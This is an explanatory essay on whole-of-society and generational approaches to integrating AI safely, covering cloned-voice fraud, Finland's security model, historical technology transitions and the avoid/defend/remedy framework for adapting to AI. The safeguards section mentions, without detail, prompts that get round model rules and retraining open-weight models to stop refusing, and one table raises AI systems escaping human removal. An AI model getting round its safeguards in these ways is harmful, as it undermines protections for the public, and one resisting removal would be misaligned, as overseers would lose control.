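# Whole-of-society and generational approaches to integrating AI safely

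## What is a whole-of-society approach to AI?

A whole-of-society approach to artificial intelligence (AI) is a plan that gives defined roles to companies, unions, schools, charities, communities and citizens, as well as the state. Its supporters think that AI developers and regulators cannot make the technology safe by themselves, because much depends on who uses it, for what, and how well banks, courts, schools and families have prepared. Many supporters also expect the work to take decades. The idea predates modern AI and comes from public health and civil defence, where governments have tried it for long enough to provide some evidence of where it goes wrong.

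Cloned-voice fraud is the kind of problem that supporters of a whole-of-society approach have in mind. In a case from Kolkata that came to light in August 2026, a 67-year-old man took a call from someone who sounded exactly like his acquaintance Ajoy. The caller said a relative was in hospital and needed money urgently. The man sent Rs 95,990 in less than an hour, then reached the real Ajoy, who had never called. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) presents the case as a warning about voice cloning, in which software generates speech that closely resembles a particular person's. A year earlier, a retiree in Florida gave a courier $15,000 in cash after hearing what she took to be her daughter crying, according to SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026). The caller had told her not to let the bank know what the money was for.

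Several parties had some chance of stopping the Kolkata payment. The maker of the cloning software could have required proof that Ajoy consented, though a determined fraudster would have looked for another tool. The phone company carried the call and the bank moved the money, but neither could see what the other saw. The police get involved only afterwards. The man who took the call could have hung up and rung Ajoy back on a saved number, as Seth advises, but somebody has to give people that advice before the call comes.

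India is acting on most of these fronts. Seth recounts that the government tightened its rules on labelling and tracing synthetic content in 2026, a national cybercrime centre is getting better at spotting suspicious accounts, researchers are building detectors for fake voices, and victims can call a national helpline. By the end of June 2026, the official reporting system had helped save more than 111 billion rupees across some 3.3 million complaints. But Indians lost about 225 billion rupees to cyber-fraud of all kinds in 2025 alone, and the government publishes no separate figure for cloned voices. Nobody can yet tell, therefore, whether these measures reduce voice-cloning fraud. The United States is only slightly ahead in measuring the problem. SmarterArticles reports that the FBI first counted AI-enabled fraud as its own category in April 2026.

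### The basic terms

In a whole-of-government approach, ministries and agencies follow one plan instead of each acting on its own. A whole-of-society approach extends that plan to everyone else who has a role.

Adopting AI, regulating it and integrating it safely are different things, though people often confuse them. Adoption means putting AI to use. A bank that lets an AI agent answer its phones has adopted AI, and a government can increase adoption with subsidies without making anyone safer. Regulation means binding rules for those who build, sell or use AI, such as India's labelling rules. Safe integration means bringing AI into work, public services and daily life while keeping its harms within limits that the society accepts. To limit harm from cloned voices, for example, banks might have to stop treating a voice as proof of identity, and helplines might need enough staff at night.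 A country could have high adoption and strict laws and still integrate AI badly, for instance because its regulator lacks institutional capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal powers, data and routines that let an organisation do its job. The definition of safe integration leaves open the political question of who decides which limits the society accepts.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with the hardware can run or change the model.

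A country can use that time in different ways. Non-proliferation limits harm by restricting who can obtain dangerous capabilities, for example by keeping cloning tools away from fraudsters. Societal adaptation reduces the harm a given capability causes at a given level of diffusion, as when families learn to ring back. Societal resilience is a society's broader ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks of any sort.

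### Public health and civil defence

Health officials faced a similar problem long before AI researchers did. The food system, transport, schools and the environment all affect people's health, but a health minister runs none of them. In the WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Governance for health in the 21st century* (2011), Ilona Kickbusch and David Gleicher describe how health policy widened in response. It began with joint projects between sectors, then moved to "health in all policies", under which every ministry considers how its decisions affect health. Whole-of-society approaches then added business, civil society and parliamentarians. Kickbusch and Gleicher recommend these approaches for "wicked problems", issues that strongly resist resolution, such as obesity and pandemic preparedness.

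They argue that goodwill is not enough, and that agencies that must work together need a mandate, incentives, audits, budgetary instruments, pooled resources and realistic time frames. They also report that a mix of approaches "might be up to twice as effective" as the best single measure. That claim deserves some caution because their study reviews case studies, and is better evidence of what health officials had come to believe by 2011 than of what works.

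Civil defence separately led to a similar approach, and Finland, which borders Russia, took it further than most countries. *The Legal Foundations of Finland's Model of Comprehensive Security* (Paasonen and Widlund, 2026) traces the Finnish version to two laws of 1958, one on civil protection and one on emergency stockpiles. Courses in civil protection leadership began the next year, and industry set up its own board to prepare companies for emergencies. By 1976 the board was also teaching firms about security in normal times. The government officially defined the resulting model in 2012, under the name "comprehensive security".

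### How Finland divides the work

The current edition of the model is the Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025). It starts from seven vital functions that must keep running whatever happens:

- leadership
- international and EU activities
- defence capability
- internal security
- the economy, infrastructure and security of supply (keeping essential goods and services available)
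- the functional capacity of the population, and services
- psychological resilience

Officials assess what threatens these functions, and the government sets 56 "strategic tasks" to protect them, naming the ministries responsible for each. Where several ministries share a task, the one listed first coordinates the work and compiles the reports. Eight ministries prepare for biological threats, and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health is listed first, so it coordinates them. This simple rule is useful because any number of bodies can take part and there is still a single point of contact. However, the list assigns recovery from crises and the promotion of voluntary work to "all ministries and organisations", without putting any of them first.

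Companies are involved because they own most of the infrastructure that the vital functions need. In many sectors the law requires them to keep operating in all circumstances, and they plan with the authorities in industry groups called pools. Associations train people, organise volunteers and supply expertise, mostly by agreement or by choice. Individuals have some legal duties (schooling, taxes, national defence) and are otherwise generally expected to prepare as well as they can.

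A Security Committee attached to the Ministry of Defence monitors the whole system and reports to the country's leaders every year. It advises and coordinates but does not take command in a crisis. Paasonen and Widlund explain that, as the government said in 2012, the label "comprehensive security" gives no one new powers, and that authorities draw their powers from emergency legislation and the laws of each sector.

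The most favourable figure on how well Finland's system works comes from a body inside it. *We need to keep working together*, from the Security Committee's secretariat, reports that 86 per cent of the preparedness measures for 2023 went ahead as planned. This figure counts completed measures, and a country can complete its measures but still have chosen the wrong ones. Real crises are a better test, and the National Audit Office of Finland found that the country's emergency supply fund kept essential maritime transport running early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The office also judged that central government had done well overall in preparing for NATO membership, although it noted trouble with cooperation across ministries.

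The most relevant audit for AI is probably the one on cybersecurity, which Finland runs on the same model. In *State of cybersecurity management in the central government* (2025), the National Audit Office of Finland credits agencies with better cooperation and welcomes the single joint plan that replaced four separate programmes. However, the plan has no budget. Each part of government finds its own resources, so nobody can move money to the country's top priorities. No single body has overall responsibility, and unfinished measures reappear in the next plan.

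Funding is a wider problem. According to the National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025), the government set its priorities for security of supply without costing them, and ministries do not track what they spend. Some agencies had set aside no money even for critical functions, and the emergency supply fund ended up paying the salaries of officials at the national cybersecurity centre. The fund has a balance sheet of €2.1 billion, but most of it is tied up in stockpiled goods, and after inflation, the fee that finances the fund raises little more than half of what it did in the early 2000s. Nobody knows what companies spend on their share. Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, also complains that preparedness work has paid limited attention to communities.

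Finland assigns tasks clearly but is weaker at funding and prioritising them. Its model is also more a template for AI policy than an example of it, since none of the 56 task headings mentions AI. The National Emergency Supply Agency, which runs the fund, observes in its 2025 annual report, though, that growing dependence on AI and automated systems makes society both more efficient and more vulnerable. After surveying the cyber defences of critical firms that year, the agency also concluded that technology and threats were changing much faster than organisations could, which is a concern for a model that took more than sixty years to build.

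### "Reverse alignment"

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Noema, 2026), Weyl, Evans and White argue that this is half of the job. Even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm, or much less good than it might, in a country whose courts, workplaces and elections were not ready for it. The other half, which they call "reverse alignment", is redesigning institutions, norms, skills and rules so that societies can use AI safely and share the benefits. They compare the scale of this task to that of industrialisation and electrification, and they expect three kinds of failure if societies neglect the task.

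"Productivity without prosperity" is an economic outcome in which output rises without most households becoming more secure. Like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology that people use across the economy, and its full benefits come only after they reorganise work around it. That requires heavy spending on new processes and skills. If the spending lags, employers reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, which leads to this outcome.

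When text, images and code cost almost nothing to produce, the human attention needed to check them becomes scarce. Cloned voices are an example of "execution without verification". A familiar voice used to be decent evidence of who was calling because it was hard to fake. Similarly, AI lets anyone produce a legal filing that looks plausible, and judges still have to read it.

The remaining failure, "capacity without constraint", concerns the state and other large organisations. Weyl and colleagues point out that government has always had unwritten limits, because building a case against someone takes effort and officials can run only so many investigations at once. Those limits screened out many baseless or vindictive cases. AI removes them, and power moves towards the executive unless courts, legislatures and citizens get stronger tools too. Weyl and colleagues want permanent audit trails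 for government decisions that involve AI, and public legal models that help ordinary people contest those decisions. A whole-of-society approach is also exposed to this failure, since a national plan that links ministries, companies and schools could easily become another instrument of central control.

The diagnosis seems stronger than the plan. The authors assert that only "a tiny fraction" of AI spending goes to institutions, but give no figure. They describe twelve "grand challenges", from identity systems to retraining, without saying who should take on each one or what it would cost. They also propose speeding up institutions rather than slowing down the technology, which may be partly explained by the fact that two of the three work for Microsoft. To their credit, they acknowledge that coalitions of officials, technologists and planners formed around "smart cities" about a decade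 ago, and that most struggled to deliver. They write that experts from different fields often discover that they disagree about which problem they are solving.

### What "generational" can mean

The Noema essay has "the next decade" in its title but compares the task it describes to changes that took several decades. Such looseness about timescale is common because people use "generational" in at least three senses.

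A "generational" approach to AI is often just a long-term one. Training teachers, rewriting laws and rebuilding workplaces take longer than one term of office, so the plan has to outlast the government that starts it. Isherwood's *A black sky and some green shoots* (2023) made an early case for this kind of long-term plan. He wanted AI policy to combine a "mission economy", in which government sets a public goal and organises partners around it, with a "just transition", which spreads the costs and gains of change fairly. He acknowledged that such programmes can fail because they lack money or expertise, because their policies do not fit together, or because a new government abandons them.

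"Generational" can also refer to a cohort, the children who grow up with AI. A child who starts school in 2026 at the age of six will turn 65 in 2085. What schools do now will matter throughout that time, and nobody can confidently predict what work will look like for most of it.

The third sense is moral and concerns people not yet born, who cannot vote, complain or sue. Isherwood appeals to "inter-generational justice" and worries about path dependency, in which early choices entrench particular firms and standards until later governments can hardly shift them. Taking that worry seriously means favouring choices that a later generation can undo. But one can accept the practical case for a long horizon without holding any view about the unborn, and anyone who calls a plan generational should state whether they mean the practical case or the moral one.

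### Telling a programme from a slogan

Almost anyone can endorse shared responsibility for AI. In *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*, an October 2026 article from the United Nations University, Marwala calls for inclusion, adaptability, evidence and international coordination. These principles are sensible, but they do not specify what steps a particular ministry or company should take now, or who should pay for them.

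The conditions in the WHO study, and the gaps that Finland's auditors found, suggest six things to look for in a plan. A plan can miss one or two and still do some good, as Finland's cybersecurity plan presumably does. One that misses most of them is a slogan. For a national programme against cloned-voice fraud, the six would look something like this:

- A stated aim that the programme could fail to reach. "Halve losses within five years" qualifies, and "build resilience to AI fraud" does not.
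- Named duties. "Banks should do more" names nobody. "The central bank will require a delay on large first-time transfers" does.
- Money, with a budget line for each task and an honest estimate of what companies and charities will have to spend themselves.
- A coordinator who can put one ministry's task ahead of another's. A committee that can only invite people to meetings will struggle.
- Measurement by someone outside the programme. India would first have to start counting cloned-voice cases separately.
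- A time horizon with dates in it, some of them early enough that the officials who made the promise will still be in their posts.

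## How did societies absorb earlier technologies, and how long did it take?

Weyl and colleagues write that industrialisation and electrification each took decades of deliberate investment. They are right about the timescale. American factories had electric motors for almost forty years before they gained much from them, British wages lagged behind output for about sixty years, and high school took thirty years to become normal for American teenagers. Cars had been killing Americans for two-thirds of a century before Congress made a federal agency responsible for road safety. It is more doubtful that the process was deliberate, since very little of it followed a national plan and some of the most useful steps came from people who were not thinking about the technology at all.

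### Electric motors in old factories

A single engine usually powered all the machines in a steam-powered factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, with belts carrying power down to machines that had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts and belts ran all day, however many machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

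Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883. For years most of them swapped the steam engine for a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some moved to "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. The last step was "unit drive", with a motor on every machine, though some engineers still defended group drive in 1926. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and about 78 per cent in 1929.

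The delay was partly because electricity saved little money on energy. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was at most about 3 per cent of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of that cost. The main benefit came from removing the overhead shafts, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, install cranes, put up lighter buildings and repair one section while the rest kept running. Manufacturers told engineers' meetings around 1901 that output had risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Some people at those meetings sold electrical equipment, so these figures may be too high.

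The economist Paul David made this story famous in a 1990 article on dynamos and computers. He and Gavin Wright later found, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), that productivity in US manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. According to an anonymous online summary of David's article, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, he statistically linked about half of the acceleration to the new motors.

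The surge came only in the 1920s, partly because owners had steam plants that still worked, and scrapping them did not pay. Power became much cheaper only after 1914–17, when large regional utilities under state regulation took over from small local ones. War and then the immigration laws of the 1920s also ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage of industrial workers rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to prices. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour well and keep reliable staff. The immigration laws were not intended to promote electrification, but David and Wright think the surge came from cheaper power and higher wages together.

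Britain was late to build large power networks but caught up quickly, since it could copy what had worked elsewhere. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade British factories were about as electrified as American ones. But Britain gained less from electrification. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 to 1.9 per cent in 1924–37, far below the American figure for the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that schooling was one reason. American employers could hire high school graduates who learned new routines easily, while British apprenticeships were in decline and nothing had replaced them. An overvalued pound and lost export markets also hurt Britain, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of schools.

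### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Some of the delay in cases like this may come from how productivity is measured. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that national accounts poorly measure the new processes and training that a general-purpose technology requires. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later.

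A hypothetical insurer has 100 staff who each produce $100,000 of services a year. For two years it takes ten of them off their normal work to reorganise the company around AI. The ten produce better routines worth about $1 million a year, but nobody buys those routines and statisticians do not count them. In the third year the ten go back to their old jobs, and the reorganised company produces $11.5 million of services.

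| Year | Counted output | Uncounted investment | Total | Counted output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | – | $10m | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9m | $1m | $10m | $90,000 |
| 2 | $9m | $1m | $10m | $90,000 |
| 3 | $11.5m | – | $11.5m | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, stays there, then jumps by 28 per cent in a single year, which looks roughly like a J on a graph. The fall is an illusion because the staff were as productive as before. Part of the jump is also an illusion, because some of the extra output is the return on $2 million of staff time that was not counted as investment.

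When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US productivity figures for hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software, the level at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official one.

The J-curve argument can be used to excuse any poor result. If the insurer's reorganisation had been a waste of time, the measured figures for the first two years would look the same. The J-curve is a good reason not to write off a technology because its early productivity figures are poor, but it does not show that productivity will rise later. David and Wright drew the same distinction for computers in 1999.

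### Engels' pause

Growth can also arrive without reaching most workers. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker in Britain with real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the period was ending. Sixty years is longer than a working life, so many people who lived through the start of industrialisation never saw the faster wage growth that followed.

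Allen's explanation is mostly about capital. New machinery increased the demand for investment, and the rate of profit rose from around 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to around half. Owners saved and invested much of their profit, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages grew along with output.

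Parliament eventually responded to industrial conditions. It restricted child labour in textile mills and created factory inspectors in 1833, limited the hours of women and young people in those mills in 1847, provided for public elementary schools in 1870 and gave trade unions legal status in 1871. Most of these laws came after wages had begun to recover, and Allen's model produces the recovery without them, so the reforms cannot be credited with ending the pause. They may still have done a great deal of good that real wages do not measure, such as moving young children from mills to schools.

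Historians also disagree about how much of a pause there was. Some blame the weak wages on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Gregory Clark thinks workers did better than Allen's figures suggest, though Allen finds Clark's data unconvincing. Nicholas Crafts accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. In his account, wages kept pace with the value of what workers produced, but their buying power lagged because the goods workers bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made. The dispute matters when the episode is cited as a warning about AI, because in Allen's account the technology itself shifted income towards owners for decades, while in Crafts's account cheaper food might have fixed much of the problem.

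### The high school movement

The growth of American high schools is a clear case of a society preparing a whole generation for a different economy. Goldin and Katz (2011) report in *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* that enrolment rose from 18 per cent of young people in 1910 to 71 per cent in 1940, and the share who graduated rose from 9 to 51 per cent.

High schools also changed what they taught. The older schools mainly prepared a few students for college, with plenty of Latin and ancient history. In *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education*, Goldin (1998) describes how schools added typing, accounting, mechanical drawing and other subjects that employers wanted. She calls the expansion primarily a grass-roots movement led by parents, employers and young people themselves. There were almost 130,000 school districts, and in the 1920s the federal government supplied less than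 half a per cent of school revenue.

Laws on school attendance and child labour explain little of the rise in high school enrolment between 1910 and 1938, although states were tightening them at the time. Enrolment rose by about 50 percentage points, and Goldin and Katz, who compared states that changed their laws at different times, attribute only 3.4 of those points to the laws. Growing prosperity, which they measure crudely by the number of cars per person, could account for 21. The rule with the most consistent effect made employers release working teenagers for a few hours of classes each week, perhaps because it made teenagers more expensive to hire. States also helped by setting standards for graduation, and some passed "free tuition" laws, which made a district without a high school pay for its children to attend one elsewhere.

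The United States expanded secondary schooling enormously in thirty years with hardly any direction from the national government. This counts against the view that a whole-of-society approach needs strong central direction, but in most other countries central government did coordinate the expansion. South Korea raised its graduation rate from 25 to 88 per cent between 1954 and 1984, also in thirty years. Local control in the United States made progress uneven. Richer and more homogeneous places built up their high schools sooner, and most northern and western states moved faster than the South.

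Changing the schools alone took thirty years. Americans born in 1896 completed an average of 8.6 years of education, compared with 11 years for those born in 1925. A boy who left school at 14 in 1910 could still have been working in 1960, and the new high schools had done little for him. Among those who did benefit, ordinary office workers saw their wage advantage fall sharply as more people qualified for their jobs. Goldin regards this as a success for equality, though some graduates presumably earned less than they had hoped.

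### Safer driving

Road deaths are easier to measure than the effects of most technologies. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 36 road deaths in 1900, when the United States had 8,000 motor vehicles, a rate of 36 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By 1923 the rate had fallen to 18.65, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*.

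Congress passed its two main road safety laws in September 1966. An article in Common Dreams (2010) celebrates the fall in the death rate that followed, from 5.49 in 1966 to 1.13 in 2009, or 79 per cent in 43 years. But the rate had already fallen by about 71 per cent in the 43 years before 1966, with no federal safety law. Someone who saw only the later figures would give the laws far too much credit.

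The law probably deserves some credit. The CDC, the US public health agency, notes that the death rate had been rising for five years when Congress acted, so the earlier progress had stopped. The law also brought a better method. William Haddon, the first head of the federal road safety agency, was a public health physician who treated crashes as a problem of drivers, vehicles and surroundings together, instead of just blaming careless drivers. Results still took time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016) reports that deaths peaked at almost 55,000 in 1972. By 2013 the number was under 33,000, despite far more drivers and traffic.

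The cause of the improvement is much harder to establish. *Highway Safety 1979*, a federal report, attributes a 39 per cent drop in the death rate since 1966 to the government's standards and programmes. However, figures from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics show that the rate fell from 4.7 to 3.4 between 1970 and 1975, then hardly changed over the next five years. The earlier period also included an oil crisis and a new national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and the trend alone does not show how much of the fall was due to these and how much to the safety standards.

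Vehicles are the best-studied part of road safety. According to Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began evaluating individual safety features in 1975 and had covered virtually all of them by 2014. In *Saving lives and preventing injuries on our nation's roads*, NHTSA estimates that these features saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Roads improved over the same period. In *Celebrating Thousands of Lives Saved on the Road*, Rabinowitz (2012) recalls that around 1960 most American roads had no lighting, guardrails were rare and traffic signs differed from place to place.

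Licensing, insurance and public campaigns must have had some effect, but their separate effects are difficult to measure because each works partly through the others. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, for example, as 24/7 Wall St. (2022) recounts, but no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984. The estimate of lives saved by vehicle technology includes those saved by seat belts, though it also took laws, police and years of advertising to get drivers to wear them. Insurance mainly pays victims, and it prevents crashes only if the threat of higher premiums makes people drive more carefully.

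### Perez's two periods

The economist Carlota Perez has tried to fit histories like these into one pattern. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), which Weyl and colleagues cite for their view of history, she identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting about half a century. In the first part, the "installation period", investors pour money into the new industries, inequality grows, and a bubble forms and bursts. A turning point follows, in which governments may rewrite the rules. If they do it well, a "deployment period" begins, in which the technology spreads through the whole economy and its benefits are more widely shared. Her best example is probably the crash of 1929, the reforms of the 1930s and 1940s, and the long boom after the Second World War.

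Her theory appeals to supporters of a whole-of-society approach because, in it, whether a golden age arrives depends on institutions. Critics doubt that the pattern exists. Economists had been arguing about "long waves" well before her book, and in 1984 Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak objected that nobody had shown why innovation should produce them at regular intervals. Five cases are also very few, especially when the author can choose where each one begins and ends. The dot-com crash of 2000 looked like the end of an installation period, but another crash followed in 2008, and the turning point has had to be extended to include both.

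Electrification does not fit Perez's scheme neatly either. Her age of steel and electricity begins in 1875 and ends by about 1918, just before electric motors gave American factories a great boost. She could reply that the boost belongs to the next revolution, mass production, which did depend on those motors. But then the 1920s fall in that revolution's installation period, before the benefits are supposed to arrive. David and Wright have a related doubt about the growing list of general-purpose technologies, which by the 1990s ran from the waterwheel to the laser. They question whether history has been long enough for so many revolutions.

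### How far the comparison with AI holds

People chose all these cases knowing how they ended, which weakens them as evidence. Weyl and colleagues are open about this, describing their five examples as "successful institutional adjustments": the reforms of the American Progressive Era, the Bretton Woods financial system, the computer network ARPANET, India's digital identity and payment systems, and Taiwan's online democracy. Such a list cannot show how often countries made similar efforts and failed. Comparing two countries that had the same technology is more informative, so Britain's weaker gains from electric power are useful evidence, even though the reasons for them are uncertain.

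Reform also tended to follow trouble. Bretton Woods came after a depression and two world wars, the agency behind ARPANET was created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and Taiwan's reforms followed protesters' occupation of the legislature. Congress acted on road safety when the death rate was rising. The high school movement is an encouraging exception because it began in fairly good times. Still, a government that wants to prepare for AI before anything goes badly wrong has relatively few precedents.

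The most serious difference between AI and the dynamo is that AI models have begun to help build their successors. Weyl and colleagues mention data on this that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in June 2026. If this trend continues, an organisation could spend three years reorganising around a system that no longer exists by the time it finishes. Regulators may have a similar problem. NHTSA could spend almost forty years evaluating car safety features because features such as seat belts still worked in much the same way over that time.

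Writers disagree about what this history implies for AI. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification to argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, since people and organisations can change only so fast. They may be right, but history cannot settle the question. David and Wright warned against using the dynamo to predict how computers would spread, because the path depends on decisions that people have not yet made. AI might also do some of the reorganising itself, which could shorten the delay. But a point in the summary of David's article suggests a longer one. Owners eventually had to replace old factory buildings because they wore out, whereas a company's data and procedures do not wear out, so a firm can keep bad ones indefinitely.

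The lengths of time are therefore the least reliable thing to take from these cases. A more reliable finding is that the technology did little by itself, and that the people making or using it usually did not control what else was needed. A factory owner could not make electricity cheap, and a carmaker could not make people wear seat belts. American parents and school boards did very well without a grand plan, so the cases do not prove that anyone needs one, but they do suggest asking what sets the pace of each task. A bank could start delaying large first-time transfers within months if its regulator insisted, whereas a child who starts school this year will not reach the labour market for more than a decade, whatever happens to AI.

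Faster adoption also carries risks, as India found. Weyl and colleagues credit its digital systems with bringing hundreds of millions of people into banking very quickly. The biometric identity system at their centre now covers more than 1.3 billion people. But people it failed to recognise could lose food rations or pensions, and this happened disproportionately to low-caste, tribal and migrant communities.

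## Why are safeguards on AI models not enough, and what else can a society do?

AI developers are in a similar position to carmakers in the 1960s, who could build safer cars but did not control the roads, drivers or hospitals. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users type and what the model produces, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. These safeguards prevent some misuse. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, cites Anthropic's report that it detected and blocked an attempt in September 2025 to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. But an attacker whom Anthropic blocks can try another model, and more models become available every year.

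### The limits of safeguards

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that safeguards will become less effective as AI gets cheaper. By one estimate, OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government can supervise a handful of large laboratories, but supervising every small firm, and perhaps one day individuals, would be impractical, and few people would want to live under that much supervision.

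Safeguards can also be left out, removed or bypassed. Some developers never add them because safeguards can make a product worse. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, often cheaply, and users of closed models find prompts that get around the rules. Models can also leak. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and a copy appeared online a week later.

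Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, that websites can deter casual misuse by taking copies down, but a motivated person will find another copy. However, they report that removing harmful material before training can protect a model against later tampering ten times better than defences that developers add afterwards, though the model may lose useful abilities. For example, a model that knows no virology cannot help either a terrorist making a virus or a vaccine researcher.

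### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, the use leads to an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message written for one person. Suppose the criminal uses an AI model to write to thousands of people at an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when someone falls for a message and the criminal gets into confidential files. The wider impact may come much later, if a foreign government buys the files and copies a weapon.

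Safeguards on AI models try to control how capabilities are developed and spread. Societal adaptation assumes that people already have a capability and tries to reduce the harm that follows. Bernardi and colleagues compare the two approaches to cutting emissions and building flood defences in climate policy.

Avoidance means making harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could keep its staff's names and contact details off the internet, and governments could prosecute more phishing gangs. Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because it deters people. Defence means making the messages fail once they arrive, through staff training, warnings on suspicious emails, or a rule that opening the most sensitive files requires a colleague's approval. Remedy means limiting the damage when a message succeeds. The manufacturer could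 keep misleading documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot tell which to trust. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the same researchers, adds insurance and compensation for victims.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same categories to larger threats:

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake media in an election | Make interference a crime; require proof that a human is behind each social media account | Record where images and videos came from; teach voters to be wary | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the vote |
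| Cyberattack on essential services | Agree with other countries to pursue attackers | Use AI to find and fix flaws; share warnings | Keep backup power in hospitals; practise restarting the grid |
| AI making too many high-stakes decisions | Limit automation until systems prove trustworthy | Require human approval and audits; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful systems from their roles |

Some of these measures are well tried. For example, Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections. The last row is the least convincing, because removing a harmful AI system from its role is a remedy only while people still have the power to do it. Bernardi and colleagues offer the examples to aid brainstorming and do not claim that any particular measure works.

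### What each kind of measure changes

A rough formula for the yearly cost of phishing is

attempts × success rate × loss per success.

All the figures below are invented. In this imaginary country, AI tools let criminals send five times as many messages and make each message twice as likely to work. Avoidance then cuts attempts by 40 per cent, defence halves the success rate, and remedy reduces the loss from each success by 30 per cent.

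| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 1 million | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20m |
| AI tools, no adaptation | 5 million | 0.2% | $20,000 | $200m |
| Avoidance only | 3 million | 0.2% | $20,000 | $120m |
| Defence only | 5 million | 0.1% | $20,000 | $100m |
| Remedy only | 5 million | 0.2% | $14,000 | $140m |
| All three | 3 million | 0.1% | $14,000 | $42m |

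No single measure cuts the loss by more than half, but the three together cut it by 79 per cent, because their effects multiply. Even so, the country still loses twice as much as it did before AI. How much each measure saves also depends on the others. Remedy saves $60 million on its own, but only $18 million in a country that already has the other two, so a measure that would be worth its cost alone may not be worth adding last.

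The arithmetic doesn't account for how criminals would respond. If messages cost almost nothing to send, a gang can respond to better spam filters by sending twice as many, which would bring the loss in the "defence only" case back to $200 million. The last column also depends on whether it counts the victims' losses or the whole country's. A bank that freezes a transfer in time reduces both, because it gets the money back. An insurer that pays the victim reduces only the victim's loss, since the criminal keeps the money and everyone's premiums cover the cost.

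By the same calculation, restrictions on models are worth much more if the country uses the delay to prepare. If they kept the new tools away from criminals for the first six months of a year, the country would lose $110 million that year ($10 million in the first half and $100 million in the second) instead of $200 million, a one-time saving of $90 million. If it also spent those six months putting all three measures in place, it would lose only $31 million that year and $42 million, instead of $200 million, in each later year.

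### The adaptation cycle

Criminals' tools keep changing, so a country cannot adapt once and stop. Bernardi and colleagues set out a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and assess those.
3. Put the best ones into practice, measure how well they work, and start again.

They call a society's capacity to keep doing this its resilience, which is a narrower sense of the word than the usual one.

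Early information makes the first step much easier. Developers can say when they are training a larger model, outside testers can find out what it can do before release, and companies can report how people use it afterwards. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work to protect infrastructure because they expected the spread of AI tools that find software flaws. The second step sometimes requires an invention, such as the airbag for car crashes.

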